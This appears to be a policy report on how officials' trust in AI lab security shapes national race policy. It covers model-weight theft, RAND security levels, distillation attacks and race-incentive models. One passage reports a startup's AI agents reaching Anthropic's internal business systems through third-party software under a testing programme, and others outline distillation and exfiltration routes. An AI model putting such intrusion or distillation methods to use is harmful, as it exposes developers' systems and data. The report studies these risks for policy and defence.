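# Officials' confidence in AI lab security and its effect on race policy

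## Model weights, lab security and the national lead

Governments that treat artificial intelligence as a national race, above all the United States and China, plan around a lead, usually measured as the number of months a rival country would need to match the leader's best model. This measure assumes that the rival has to develop its own model. But an AI model is a very large file of numbers, and a rival that copies the file skips most of the work. Any plan that relies on a lead therefore also relies on a judgement, stated or not, about how well a handful of private companies guard their computers. There has been much debate but little measurement of whether officials judge this correctly and what happens to policy when they do not.

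A model's weights are numbers, stored in a file, that training adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The weights that matter for a national lead are those of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability of their time, whether or not they have been released. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download them without having to steal them.

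### What a stolen copy is worth

Stolen model weights are much closer to a finished product than stolen drawings of a jet engine, which leave the thief to learn how to cast the blades. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, describes weights as the developer's whole investment in "compact, executable form", which a competitor could reuse, retrain or sell access to at almost no extra cost. RAND (2024), the American policy research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs, as well as those of the data and the improvements in method.

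According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. In 2024 RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Architecture is harder to protect than weights because many employees have to know it and one engineer can memorize it and leave. A thief might also work it out from the weights themselves.

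A single user's questions cost half a cent per thousand tokens, but a country that wanted to run a stolen model across its economy or armed forces would need many chips. The theft also would not give it the staff and know-how that produce the next model. Any advantage the victim keeps for these reasons is the residual lead. The victim's safeguards, however, do not survive the theft. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) points out that a thief can remove the safety training that a developer added before release.

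### Losing a lead without losing the weights

Research methods can leak even if the weights do not. Thiergart notes that a valuable secret may be a couple of lines of code, which is far harder to guard than a file of several terabytes, and gives the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, mentions an indictment over proprietary AI technology at Google, apparently the same case. A rival who obtains the methods still has to pay for a training run, but the run costs less or produces a better model.

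Distillation can copy some of a model's ability without a break-in. The distiller sends the model a great many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on the pairs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a "student" model learning to imitate a "teacher". In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, said that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Developers may be able to block direct campaigns fairly easily. Firms that buy conversations third parties have already had with the model are a harder problem, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

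RAND lists distillation among the ways of attacking weights, so some writers count it as a form of weight theft. For judging a lead, it is better to treat the two separately, because a developer whose weights are perfectly secure could still lose ground through distillation to anyone able to query the model.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of lab security uses a scale that RAND built from interviews with about 30 experts in government, industry and the AI companies. RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each of the scale's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to one of those classes.

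| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what RAND's benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, ordinary cloud data centres |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews, a programme for reporting flaws |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
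| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight layers |

SL4 concerns operations that a state can mount more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 concerns the handful to which it gives the highest priority. RAND cautiously defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of that handful. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with what existed then. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) set out what the level would require, including a network with no outside connections, enclaves within it for the weights, and a physical cap on the bandwidth leaving each enclave. Because the weights file is so large, the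 cap would make copying it slow. Two terabytes would take about 23 days to pass through a link that carries one megabyte a second, long enough for someone to notice.

The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. A few thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others ineffective and damaging to legitimate work. So even a well-informed official could not look up whether a given set of measures works.

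The scale measures security against particular kinds of attacker. A company at SL3 can honestly call its security strong, since it can expect to stop criminal gangs. In a national race, the attacker that matters is a rival state, so the relevant levels are SL4 and SL5.

### Where the leading developers stand

Thiergart gave the most direct estimate of lab security in May 2025. Most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to a solid SL3, a few of the most advanced were perhaps starting on SL4, and some were much lower. This was a personal estimate informed by contact with the companies. Thiergart is also an advocate for stronger security, and co-leads a task force that aims to make SL5 available to them.

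The companies' own plans fall in a similar range. An undated review by AI Lab Watch, a newsletter on AI developers' safety practices, found that three published policies promise roughly SL3 to SL4 for powerful AI. Google DeepMind recommended SL2 to SL4, with SL4 for systems that carry out AI research with almost no human involvement. The reviewer read OpenAI's "High" standard as SL2 or slightly better, but found its language too vague to check. Anthropic said it had met its ASL-3 standard, which covers most attackers but excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders who can request access to systems that process weights. AI Lab Watch calls the exclusion of insiders dubious, because many outsiders could hack an insider and gain the same access. It adds that a company could not easily demonstrate its security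 level to others even if it wanted to.

In arguing for military-grade protection, Arnold cites harsher findings from April 2025 by the consultancy Gladstone AI. Gladstone described attacks costing under $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, and thought Chinese intelligence could probably already reach important secrets, including model weights. Gladstone was assessing capability and did not document a theft.

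Evidence from 2026 is less direct. Bengio and colleagues describe security across developers as uneven. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published in July, reports how more than 20 leaders and experts ranked the field's needs. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first. Confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted or sealed off even while the model runs, came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. RAND had included confidential computing in its SL4 benchmark and recommended a device much like the module for SL5, so the ranking suggests that important parts of both levels were still unfinished in mid-2026. The RAND report and *AI Security Priorities* are not fully independent because they share authors, and several of the 2026 authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security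 assessments to AI labs.

This evidence suggests that the leading developers can probably stop most criminals, but probably not a capable state that makes stealing their weights a top priority. It is unclear how well they could defend against such a state's routine operations.

### Known thefts, leaks and a breach

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and no later case appears to have been made public by early December 2026. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recalled: a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model reported in January 2024. The two findings are compatible if a leak is distinct from theft by an intruder.

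The lack of publicly known weight thefts is weaker evidence of security than it looks. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and the most capable intruders usually stay hidden for years. Suppose that one weight theft in ten became public. If exactly one theft had happened, there would still be a 90 per cent chance that the public didn't know about it. Someone who initially put the probability of that theft at 50 per cent would therefore have reason to lower it only to about 47 per cent.

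Intruders can also get into a company's systems without reaching its models. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded some months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had found paths into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents entered through other firms' sales, human resources and IT software, under a programme that lets outsiders test Anthropic's defences, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Cathedral's draft report said the agents had reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of business systems and said that nobody had reached source code, customer conversations or model weights.

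*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Chowdhary reports that Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of overstating what the findings mean for national security and of not disclosing all of its testing, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Both companies have a commercial interest in how the episode looks, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic has customers to reassure. Alex Stamos, security chief at the software company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the invitation of the *Washington Post*. According to the Chinese news report *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), he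 thought the problem was significant and said Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

An unnamed Trump official took the episode as a sign that Chinese hackers might not be far behind. But it is weak evidence about the security of the weights. What a small startup did under bounty rules doesn't show what a state could do, and a failure in payroll or sales software doesn't necessarily mean that the systems holding a model are vulnerable. The Slack messages are more relevant to leaked methods, since staff discuss their research there. Tangermann mentions another October case, in which authorities arrested a man accused of bugging an executive conference room at OpenAI. That case is also more relevant to methods, since a microphone can record a discussion of research but can't copy a model's weights.

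### False confidence and the claim under test

A company's protection of its weights may be strong or weak against a rival state, and officials may believe, rightly or wrongly, that it is strong or weak, which gives four possible situations.

| | Officials believe protection is strong | Officials believe protection is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Protection is strong** | Justified confidence: officials count on a lead that theft is unlikely to remove | Needless doubt: the lead is safer than officials think |
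| **Protection is weak** | **False confidence: officials count on a lead that a theft could remove** | Justified doubt: officials know that a theft could remove the lead |

The cell in bold is the case at issue. Evidence on lab security suggests that the bottom row applies, at least against the most capable states, but it cannot show which column officials are in. Officials can be falsely confident even if nothing has been stolen. Their confidence could last for years without visible harm if no rival tried hard enough to steal anything, or if one succeeded and kept quiet.

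The claim under test is a chain with three steps:

1. Officials trust that frontier weights are well protected, when they are not.
2. Because of that trust, they overrate the lead, counting on more months than they would if they allowed for theft.
3. Because they overrate the lead, they change policy, by speeding up development, weakening safeguards or neglecting to plan for a theft.

The chain can break at any step. Officials may already suspect that lab security is weak. They may trust the labs but still expect distillation to close the gap, so good security adds little to their estimate of the lead. Or they may overestimate the lead and slow down, because a government that believes it is far ahead has less reason to hurry. No published study appears to have tested the whole chain on real officials, and writers who come close usually make a narrower claim. Gekker and colleagues, for instance,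 argue that a theft could erase years of advantage and make racing worse, but this claim doesn't address what officials believe before a theft.

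## The view that trust in security encourages racing

The simplest argument that trust in lab security encourages racing is that good security makes winning more valuable and losing worse. Suppose two countries are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at nearly all mental work. If the loser can copy the winner's model weights within weeks, both countries will soon have AGI, so it matters less which one wins. Good security makes copying harder, which gives each country more reason to try to come first.

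This argument comes mostly from short posts and comments on online AI safety forums, and people make it tentatively. They suggest that better security could encourage racing as a side effect, but they don't recommend leaving weights exposed. They discuss actual security, so applying their argument to officials' belief that weights are secure is an inference, though a natural one, since a government can only act on the chance of theft that it expects.

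### Two extreme worlds

*Hot Take*, a short post on a forum for effective altruists, compares two extremes. In the first, anyone can steal any model as soon as a developer has trained it. Training then brings neither profit nor military advantage, and only philanthropists who think the world should have AGI would pay for it. In the second, theft is impossible, and the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate everyone else. Actual security lies in between. According to the post, states could almost certainly steal from any of the three biggest developers, criminal gangs and rival companies might be able to, and most individuals could not. Each improvement in security shuts out some of these thieves, which makes investing and racing more attractive.

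That last step works better for companies than for governments. Any thief who sells access to a stolen model can take a company's customers, so the company gains whenever it shuts out another group. A government in a national race cares mainly about the rival state, and moving a lab from SL1 to SL3 may hardly change that state's chances of stealing a model. A well-informed official would then have no more reason to race than before, but one who had heard only that security was improving might think otherwise, so progress at the labs could produce false confidence.

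The post deliberately leaves out misuse and concedes that anyone who worries mainly about misuse has a much stronger case for better security. It adds that companies whose models are obviously easy to steal might decide not to create dangerous capabilities, because they could foresee the misuse.

### Fear of a model that a rival cannot inspect

Security might also encourage racing by making countries fear that their rivals are ahead. A country that can't steal its rival's best model has to guess how good that model is. Suppose two countries are level, but each sees a 30 per cent chance that the other is well ahead. If falling behind would be disastrous, each will invest more in case the other is ahead. Each then notices the other's extra spending and increases its own. If they could examine each other's models, they would see that they were level and could stop increasing their spending.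 Knowing how many nuclear warheads the other side has can calm an arms race in the same way.

The comparison with warheads is imperfect, because stealing a model gives the thief the model itself, which may help build the next one, while counting warheads doesn't give the inspector any. In principle a country could let its rival query a model without handing over the weights, but the rival would find it hard to tell whether this was the country's strongest model or whether the developer had hidden some of its abilities. Ordinary spying might also tell each side enough about the other's models without any theft of weights.

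*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, also asks whether security for AI development is bad because it restricts what countries can see of each other. The question matters most for a standoff in which countries deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes such a standoff and predicts that it will give states a reason to become more transparent, since transparency lowers the risk of sabotage or a pre-emptive attack. According to the research agenda, the standoff requires security strong enough to keep models from non-state groups but weak enough for governments to see each other's progress and interfere with it. The agenda leaves open what level of security is right.

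Fear of a rival's hidden model does little to support the claim that false confidence encourages racing, however, because that fear depends on whether the rival's labs are actually secure. If American officials wrongly believe that their labs are secure, Chinese intelligence may still be able to look inside, and China then has no extra reason to fear a hidden model. The link between false confidence and racing therefore has to rest on the value of winning the race.

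### When racing pays

The argument about the prize amounts to an inequality. Racing pays when

d(1 − q)G > c

where

- d is the amount by which racing raises a country's chance of being first;
- q is the chance, as officials see it, that the loser will copy the winner's model before the winner has made use of its lead;
- G is the value of winning over losing if there is no theft;
- c is the cost of racing, including any extra risk of accidents.

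Without theft, coming first is worth G more than coming second. If a theft puts the two countries level, it no longer matters which was first. If the chance of such a theft is q, coming first is worth (1 − q)G more on average, and racing raises the chance of coming first by d. Formal race models contain a quantity much like G. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a player who wins safely receives 1 and a player who loses safely receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage.

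Suppose racing raises the chance of being first by 20 percentage points (d = 0.2), and that G is 100 and c is 12 in the same unit. An official who puts the chance of theft at 10 per cent expects racing to bring 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = 18, which is more than c. An official who puts it at 50 per cent expects only 10 and decides against racing. Racing breaks even when the chance of theft is 40 per cent.

Since q is a belief, officials can get it wrong. The table shows the results when they do, with not racing counted as zero.

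| Believed chance of theft | Actual chance of theft | Decision | Net gain officials expect | Actual net gain on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Race | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 50% | Don't race | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | Race | 6 | −2 |
| 10% | 30% | Race | 6 | 2 |

In the third row, officials have the false confidence that the view describes. They have the same incentive to race as if their labs were secure, but the labs are not, and their country ends up worse off than if it had not raced. Officials are also overconfident in the fourth row, but this does not change their decision, because racing would be worthwhile even at the true figure. A wrong belief about security changes the decision only if the break-even point lies between the figure officials believe and the true one.

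This makes the view less general than it appears. If racing cost 25 in the example, no amount of trust would make it worthwhile, since it could never bring more than 20. If the prize were worth 1,000 instead of 100, racing would be worthwhile until the chance of theft reached 94 per cent. People who want their country to race often describe the stakes in terms of national survival, and officials who agree with them will want to race whatever they think of lab security. Trust in security is most likely to sway officials who find the decision to race a close one.

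### Assumptions behind the inequality

In the example, a theft erases the whole gap between winner and loser, but a thief short of chips or staff would leave the victim with some of its lead. If theft removes only half the gap, an official who puts the chance of theft at 50 per cent expects racing to bring 15, and still races. For a 50 per cent chance of theft to change the decision, theft has to remove more than four fifths of the gap. The view therefore holds only if officials think that a theft is fairly likely and would be close to total defeat.

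The example also uses a single chance of theft, q, whichever country wins. Officials might instead trust their own labs but expect their spies to get into the rival's, or the other way round. Suppose that a theft leaves both countries halfway between winning and losing. Let q now be the chance of theft from the official's own country if it wins, and r the chance that it could steal from a victorious rival. Racing then brings d(1 − q/2 − r/2)G. With both chances at 50 per cent, this is 10, as before. Lowering q to 10 per cent raises it to 14, so greater trust in the country's own labs is still enough to start a race. But lowering r to 10 per cent while q stays at 50 also gives 14. In that case the official has no more confidence in the country's own labs than before, and races because a victorious rival would be hard to steal from. An observer who saw only the decision to race could not tell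 which belief led to it.

Real security can also make racing less worthwhile. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that protection against the most capable states would slow research a great deal. Staff would wait for approval before running experiments and hear less about other teams' findings, and far fewer of them could work with the latest models. The author thinks safety research might suffer most, because much of it consists of probing the most capable model available. In the example, cutting the real chance of theft from 50 to 10 per cent raises the benefit of racing from 10 to 18, but if the security measures add more than 6 to the cost, the cost still exceeds the benefit. A government that wrongly believes its labs are already secure avoids this added cost, so false confidence could encourage racing more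 than real security does.

A last assumption is that d stays the same when security improves. A country that is far ahead will probably come first even if it doesn't hurry, so racing adds little to its chances. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, uses similar reasoning to argue that better security effectively increases the American lead over China, which "probably reduces racing". If an official who lowered q from 50 to 10 per cent also lowered d from 0.2 to 0.1, the benefit of racing would fall from 10 to 9. Whether trust in security encourages racing thus depends partly on whether the higher value of winning outweighs the fall in d.

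### Theft as an argument against racing

Opponents of racing have used the threat of theft as part of their case, and an official who thinks the labs are secure can dismiss that part. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at almost everything, defeats itself. They start from two assumptions that they attribute to supporters of such a race: that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to protect their own survival.

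The risk of theft supports one part of this argument. A rival that copied the weights could cancel some of the leader's advantage at very little cost. Isolated networks and intense surveillance might help, but they are expensive and could put off talented researchers. They would also tend to concentrate the project in one place, where a single attack could do more damage. Staff might still leak secrets because of carelessness, conviction, bribery or blackmail. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

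The leader therefore faces a dilemma. If espionage works, q is high and rivals may keep pace. If it doesn't, a rival that expects to end up at the winner's mercy has a reason to attack the project before it is finished, and this risk of war makes c high. Officials with false confidence in their security would think they were in the second case when they were in the first. They might prepare for an attack while the rival quietly copied their work and had no need to attack.

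The dilemma allows for a middle outcome. Katzke and Futerman expect theft to cancel only some of the lead, so a rival might steal enough to feel less desperate without catching up. The leader would then keep part of the prize and face a lower risk of war. The scope for this outcome depends on how much of the lead remains after theft, which they don't estimate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a table of payoffs to show how theft affects the case for racing. In that case as they describe it, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race would make catastrophe more likely, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, partly because competitors could catch up by stealing the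 weights. With these changes, a country that expects its rival to hold back gains nothing by racing, since it gets 3 either way. If it expects the rival to race, racing is still better, by 1 to 0.

The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. Theft is also just one reason for the second cut, along with sabotage, military attack and the possibility that a small lead in AI gives no decisive advantage. But because the cut makes the payoff for racing alone equal to that for mutual restraint, any payoff above 3 makes racing the better choice in every case again. An official who dismissed the risk of theft might need to raise the figure only slightly to reach that point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better security, perhaps with the help of AI, could weaken their argument, but they think the major labs are unlikely to be able to rule out state theft soon.

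These two papers are about what a rational state should do, and neither claims that officials trust the labs. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) comes closer to showing how people behave, because it reports on games in which players acted out an AI race. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. The thieves often acted in secret, and players who had not secured their systems frequently discovered late in the game that all their successes might have been for nothing. These players had kept going while exposed to theft, as the view would predict, but the paper doesn't establish that they did so because they felt safe. They may not have thought about theft, and unlike officials, they had no intelligence service to warn them.

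### Why investors pay for models that states could steal

If weak security removed the reward for building powerful models, investors should be reluctant to fund them. *Hot Take* itself raises this difficulty. Its author believes governments could already steal from the leading labs, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the explicit aim of building AGI. The author has no explanation for this, and is equally puzzled that companies pay to develop models and then give away the weights.

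Part of the explanation may be that investors and governments lose different things when a model is stolen. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model is unlikely to sell it to the developer's customers, so the developer could keep most of its revenue even if its country lost its lead. A stolen copy also falls out of date when the developer releases something better, so investors who expect to profit from a series of models have less to fear from losing one.

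Investors might instead be falsely confident in lab security themselves, which would fit the view. But the size of a funding round doesn't indicate what investors believe about security, so the $40 billion isn't evidence for the view.

If the difference between investors and governments is the main explanation, the view applies to fewer decisions. Companies will keep building more powerful models because customers pay for them, whether or not a rival state can steal the weights. Trust in security could still affect government support such as subsidies, faster permits and lighter rules, but it would have much less influence on the underlying pace of commercial development.

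### When strong security arrives

The same point about commercial development leads to a more serious objection. Comparing a secure world with an insecure one treats security as fixed, but the timing of strong security may matter more. Suppose a lab with weak security builds a model for commercial reasons that makes AI research ten times faster, and the risk of theft does little to discourage it. China steals the model at once, and the US government then locks the lab down. Later models are safe from theft, but China's research is now moving much faster, so the United States races to stay ahead. Weak security hasn't prevented a race, and the theft has started one when the technology is already more dangerous. If strong security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead, a better position in negotiations, and probably more time before anyone built AI far beyond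 human ability.

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast from 2025, contains a similar episode. As *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes it, the weights of a model called Agent-2 leak to a foreign power, and the leak sets off a rush to copy and scale the system. A fictional scenario can show that such a sequence is coherent, but not how likely it is.

A defender of the original view can answer that strong security may never arrive. Thousands of people and many connected systems need some access to a widely used model, and protecting such a model from the most capable states would be unprecedented. If that protection fails, rivals can keep copying each new model and nobody gains a lasting lead, so the original argument applies again. A defender can also answer that a lab that had neglected security might have to stop work while it caught up, which would slow the race. But a government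 that had just discovered a theft might not allow the pause. The pause might also come too early, before the lab had the powerful models for which extra time would be most useful.

According to the objection, officials who trust the labs have little reason to insist on strong security early, which makes a theft more likely, and they start to race once they discover that their trust was misplaced. In the original argument, they race because they still feel safe. The timing of acceleration could therefore help to tell the two explanations apart, since it should come before any known theft under the original argument and afterwards under the objection. No theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known, so the acceleration seen so far fits the original argument better, unless governments know of thefts they have kept secret. But it is equally consistent with officials racing for reasons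 unrelated to security.

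## The view that secure weights buy time for caution

Secure model weights might also slow a race. A country that expects to stay ahead for another year can test a model thoroughly before using it to build the next one, or can pause to negotiate. Either would be dangerous if a rival could catch up next month by stealing the weights. People who hold this view can accept that security makes winning more valuable, but they expect the leader to use part of its lead for safety. If they are right, a government that trusts lab security would move more slowly, and if its trust were misplaced, it would move too slowly rather than too fast.

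### Five months or seventeen

A contributor to the same online forums has illustrated the argument with a numerical example. In it, a leading country has an AI agent that can do about 90 per cent of the work of AI research. Using all its chips, the leader needs four months to build a much better agent, which then needs four more to build one that is basically superintelligent. The rival has a fifth of the leader's computing power, so each step would take it about 20 months, even with a stolen copy of the first agent.

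On these central estimates the theft hardly matters, since the leader finishes in 8 months and the rival that stole from it in 40. But nobody knows how long a step will take. The leader's 80 per cent range for the rival runs from 5 to 80 months, so it has to allow for the rival finishing first. The rival is just as worried, because it thinks the leader might be very close. Both therefore hurry, since neither can check a promise by the other to spend half its chips on safety.

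Without the weights, the rival would first have to build its own equivalent of the leader's agent, which would take about 18 months, with an 80 per cent range of 12 to 24. Even if everything went quickly for the rival, the leader would still have 17 months (12 + 5).

| | Rival has the weights | Rival doesn't have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's earliest likely finish | 5 months | 17 months |
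| Leader's finish at full speed | 8 months | 8 months |
| Time to spare | None (3 months short) | 9 months |
| Share of chips the leader could move to safety | None | 53% |

The last row is calculated from the others. The two steps would occupy all the leader's chips for eight months. Spread over 17 months, they take up 47 per cent of the chips' capacity, which leaves 53 per cent for testing and for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

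The 12 extra months are also useful in themselves, because more chips can't speed up a negotiation. The leader could use the time to seek an agreement with the rival, develop ways for each side to check what the other does with its chips, and work out how to share the benefits and power that superintelligence would bring.

The 5-month figure is a mistake, because it is the low end of the range for one step and the thief has to complete two. The quickest likely finish is nearer 10 months with the weights and 22 without. Security still delays the thief by 12 months, but with this correction a leader at full speed would beat even a fast thief by two months. The leader's pace is also uncertain. If each step took it eight months, the top of its range, development would take 16 of the 17 months and leave almost no time for caution.

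The result also depends on how much chips matter. A stolen agent that is good at research might find ways to train its successor with less computing power, so the rival's chip shortage would slow it less. But the shortage may also be worse than in the scenario. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one, and argues that this advantage, more than a few months' lead in research, allows a slower pace. With a ratio of nine instead of five, the scenario's 5 months become 9 and its 17 months become 21. The leader could then be a little cautious even after a theft, so secure weights would be helpful but not essential. Parrack also considers that the advantage might fail if China pools its chips while American companies keep theirs separate, or if export controls break down.

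### How much time safety needs

Some people who want the United States to win the race similarly argue that the length of the lead matters. A lead of one or two years would give the winner a reasonable margin to get safety right, they say, but with only one or two months it would have to rush through the most dangerous period and take enormous risks. They think the worst time for a theft is when a model has just become able to do AI research by itself, because the thief could immediately start the same process and skip the precautions. Counting only who finishes first leaves out the difference between winning by a week and winning by a year.

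Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) sets a target of a 12-to-24-month lead over China by 2028. It argues that the United States and its allies could secure this lead, which would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI. The paper warns that in a close race, companies would feel more pressure to release models without careful safety measures, and governments might avoid regulating for fear of falling behind.

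The paper supports only part of this view. Its policy requests concern chips, distillation and exports of American AI, and none is aimed at the theft of weights. It is a small inference that a lead of this size would also need secure weights. The paper also says more about keeping the lead than about using it to be cautious. In its favourable scenario, the American advantage is still growing in 2028. The leader could slow down just enough to stop the lead growing without losing any of it, but the paper doesn't propose this.

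Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument. Tighter chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, action against distillation would protect its product, and support for exports would help it sell abroad. Scientific American makes a related point about the company's call for a pause, which sceptics saw as business strategy because it came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. A longer lead could still make caution easier, but Anthropic's interest is a reason to look for support for the argument from people who don't sell AI models.

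The lead needed depends on how quickly safety research can use the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he now believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has over China. If Lifland is right, even perfect security would buy too little time, and the main use for a lead would be to negotiate a slowdown that both countries observe.

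### The price of protection

Security measures leave more time for caution only if they save more time than they take. In the scenario, measures that slowed the leader's research by 10 per cent would move its finish from 8 months to just under 9, a small delay in exchange for 12 months of protection. Measures that halved its speed would move the finish to 16 months and use up nearly all the time they gained.

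In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that the burden of security can be kept bearable if developers concentrate on the weights. He accepts that a company couldn't tolerate a 50 per cent slowdown, and that it couldn't require security clearances when so many of its essential staff are foreign citizens. But weights are easier to guard than most secrets, because they are very large and hardly anyone needs to handle them directly. Researchers and customers can send a model questions, and sometimes retrain it, through an interface that doesn't give them access to the file.

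Brundage compares the result to a deep vault with a few well-understood channels in and out. Moving the weights would require several people's approval, and equipment at both ends of each cable would let through only permitted kinds of data. The developer could tighten these controls for its most sensitive models and relax them for others. Brundage points out that people already protect things that have to stay usable, such as nuclear weapons and the private keys that secure internet traffic depends on. Governments could pay for some of the research, and companies could share designs, so that no single developer would bear the whole cost.

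This is an argument that protection is possible, but Brundage doesn't think companies have achieved it yet, partly because confidential computing doesn't yet work for full-sized models. The comparison with private keys is also loose, since a key is tiny and its owner can keep it in a device that does very little, while a frontier model has to run on thousands of chips.

Brundage also expects that protecting most research methods, which leak more easily than weights, would cost too much. Leaked methods would shorten the 17 months, at least 12 of which the rival spends building its own version of the leader's agent. If leaks cut those 12 months to six, the leader would have 11 months in total, even with its weights perfectly safe. Brundage answers that methods are valuable only to someone with the chips to use them, so a rival short of computing power would gain less.

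### Slowing down on false confidence

A leader that wrongly believes its weights are secure may slow down and lose a race it would otherwise have won. Suppose the leader in the scenario thinks it has 17 months, puts half its chips on safety and plans to finish in month 16 instead of month 8. Its officials don't know that the rival copied the first agent at the start. Slowing down changes who wins only if the rival finishes between months 8 and 16.

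This rough estimate assumes that the thief's two steps together take a median of 40 months, with an 80 per cent range of 10 to 160 months and a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A leader at full speed then has about a 7 per cent chance of being overtaken, and a leader at half speed about 20 per cent, so false confidence adds about 13 percentage points to the risk.

In return, the leader gets a great deal of safety work. An official who thought this work would remove a larger risk of catastrophe might choose to slow down even after learning of the theft. False confidence is harmful here because officials make this choice without knowing it, accepting a 20 per cent chance of losing while believing the chance is close to zero.

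Finding the theft early would help. If the leader discovered it in month 6, with three of its eight months' work done, it could do the other five at full speed and finish in month 11. Its chance of losing would then be about 12 per cent. But RAND's experts noted that the most capable intruders usually stay hidden for years, so a government that relied on early discovery might be falsely confident about that too. The rival might also return to steal the second agent, which would save it another long step. The protection therefore has to last as long as the leader intends to go slowly.

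### Whether the leader would use the time

A leader with secure weights may still decide to stay as far ahead as possible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require American developers to use some of their lead for caution. After training a model much more capable than earlier ones, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The table shows how much of a lead the wait would use up if all progress stopped during it, counting 30 days as a month.

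| Lead | One wait of 60 to 90 days | Two such waits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 67–100% | 133–200% |
| 6 months | 33–50% | 67–100% |
| 17 months | 12–18% | 24–35% |

The scenario would involve two waits, one for each agent that helps to build a successor. The waits would add four to six months to eight months of development, so the leader would reach superintelligence in 12 to 14 months, which fits within 17 months but not within 5. A six-month lead, which is within the range Amodei gives for the current lead, would comfortably cover one wait but only just cover two.

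Progress wouldn't stop completely, because researchers could keep working with older models. Lifland modelled a wait of this length for every model improvement from January 2027. The wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, though these estimates are very uncertain. A five-month delay could still use up most of a six-month lead. The lead might shrink by less than the full delay, however, because a rival that relies on distillation would also have to wait longer for better models to copy.

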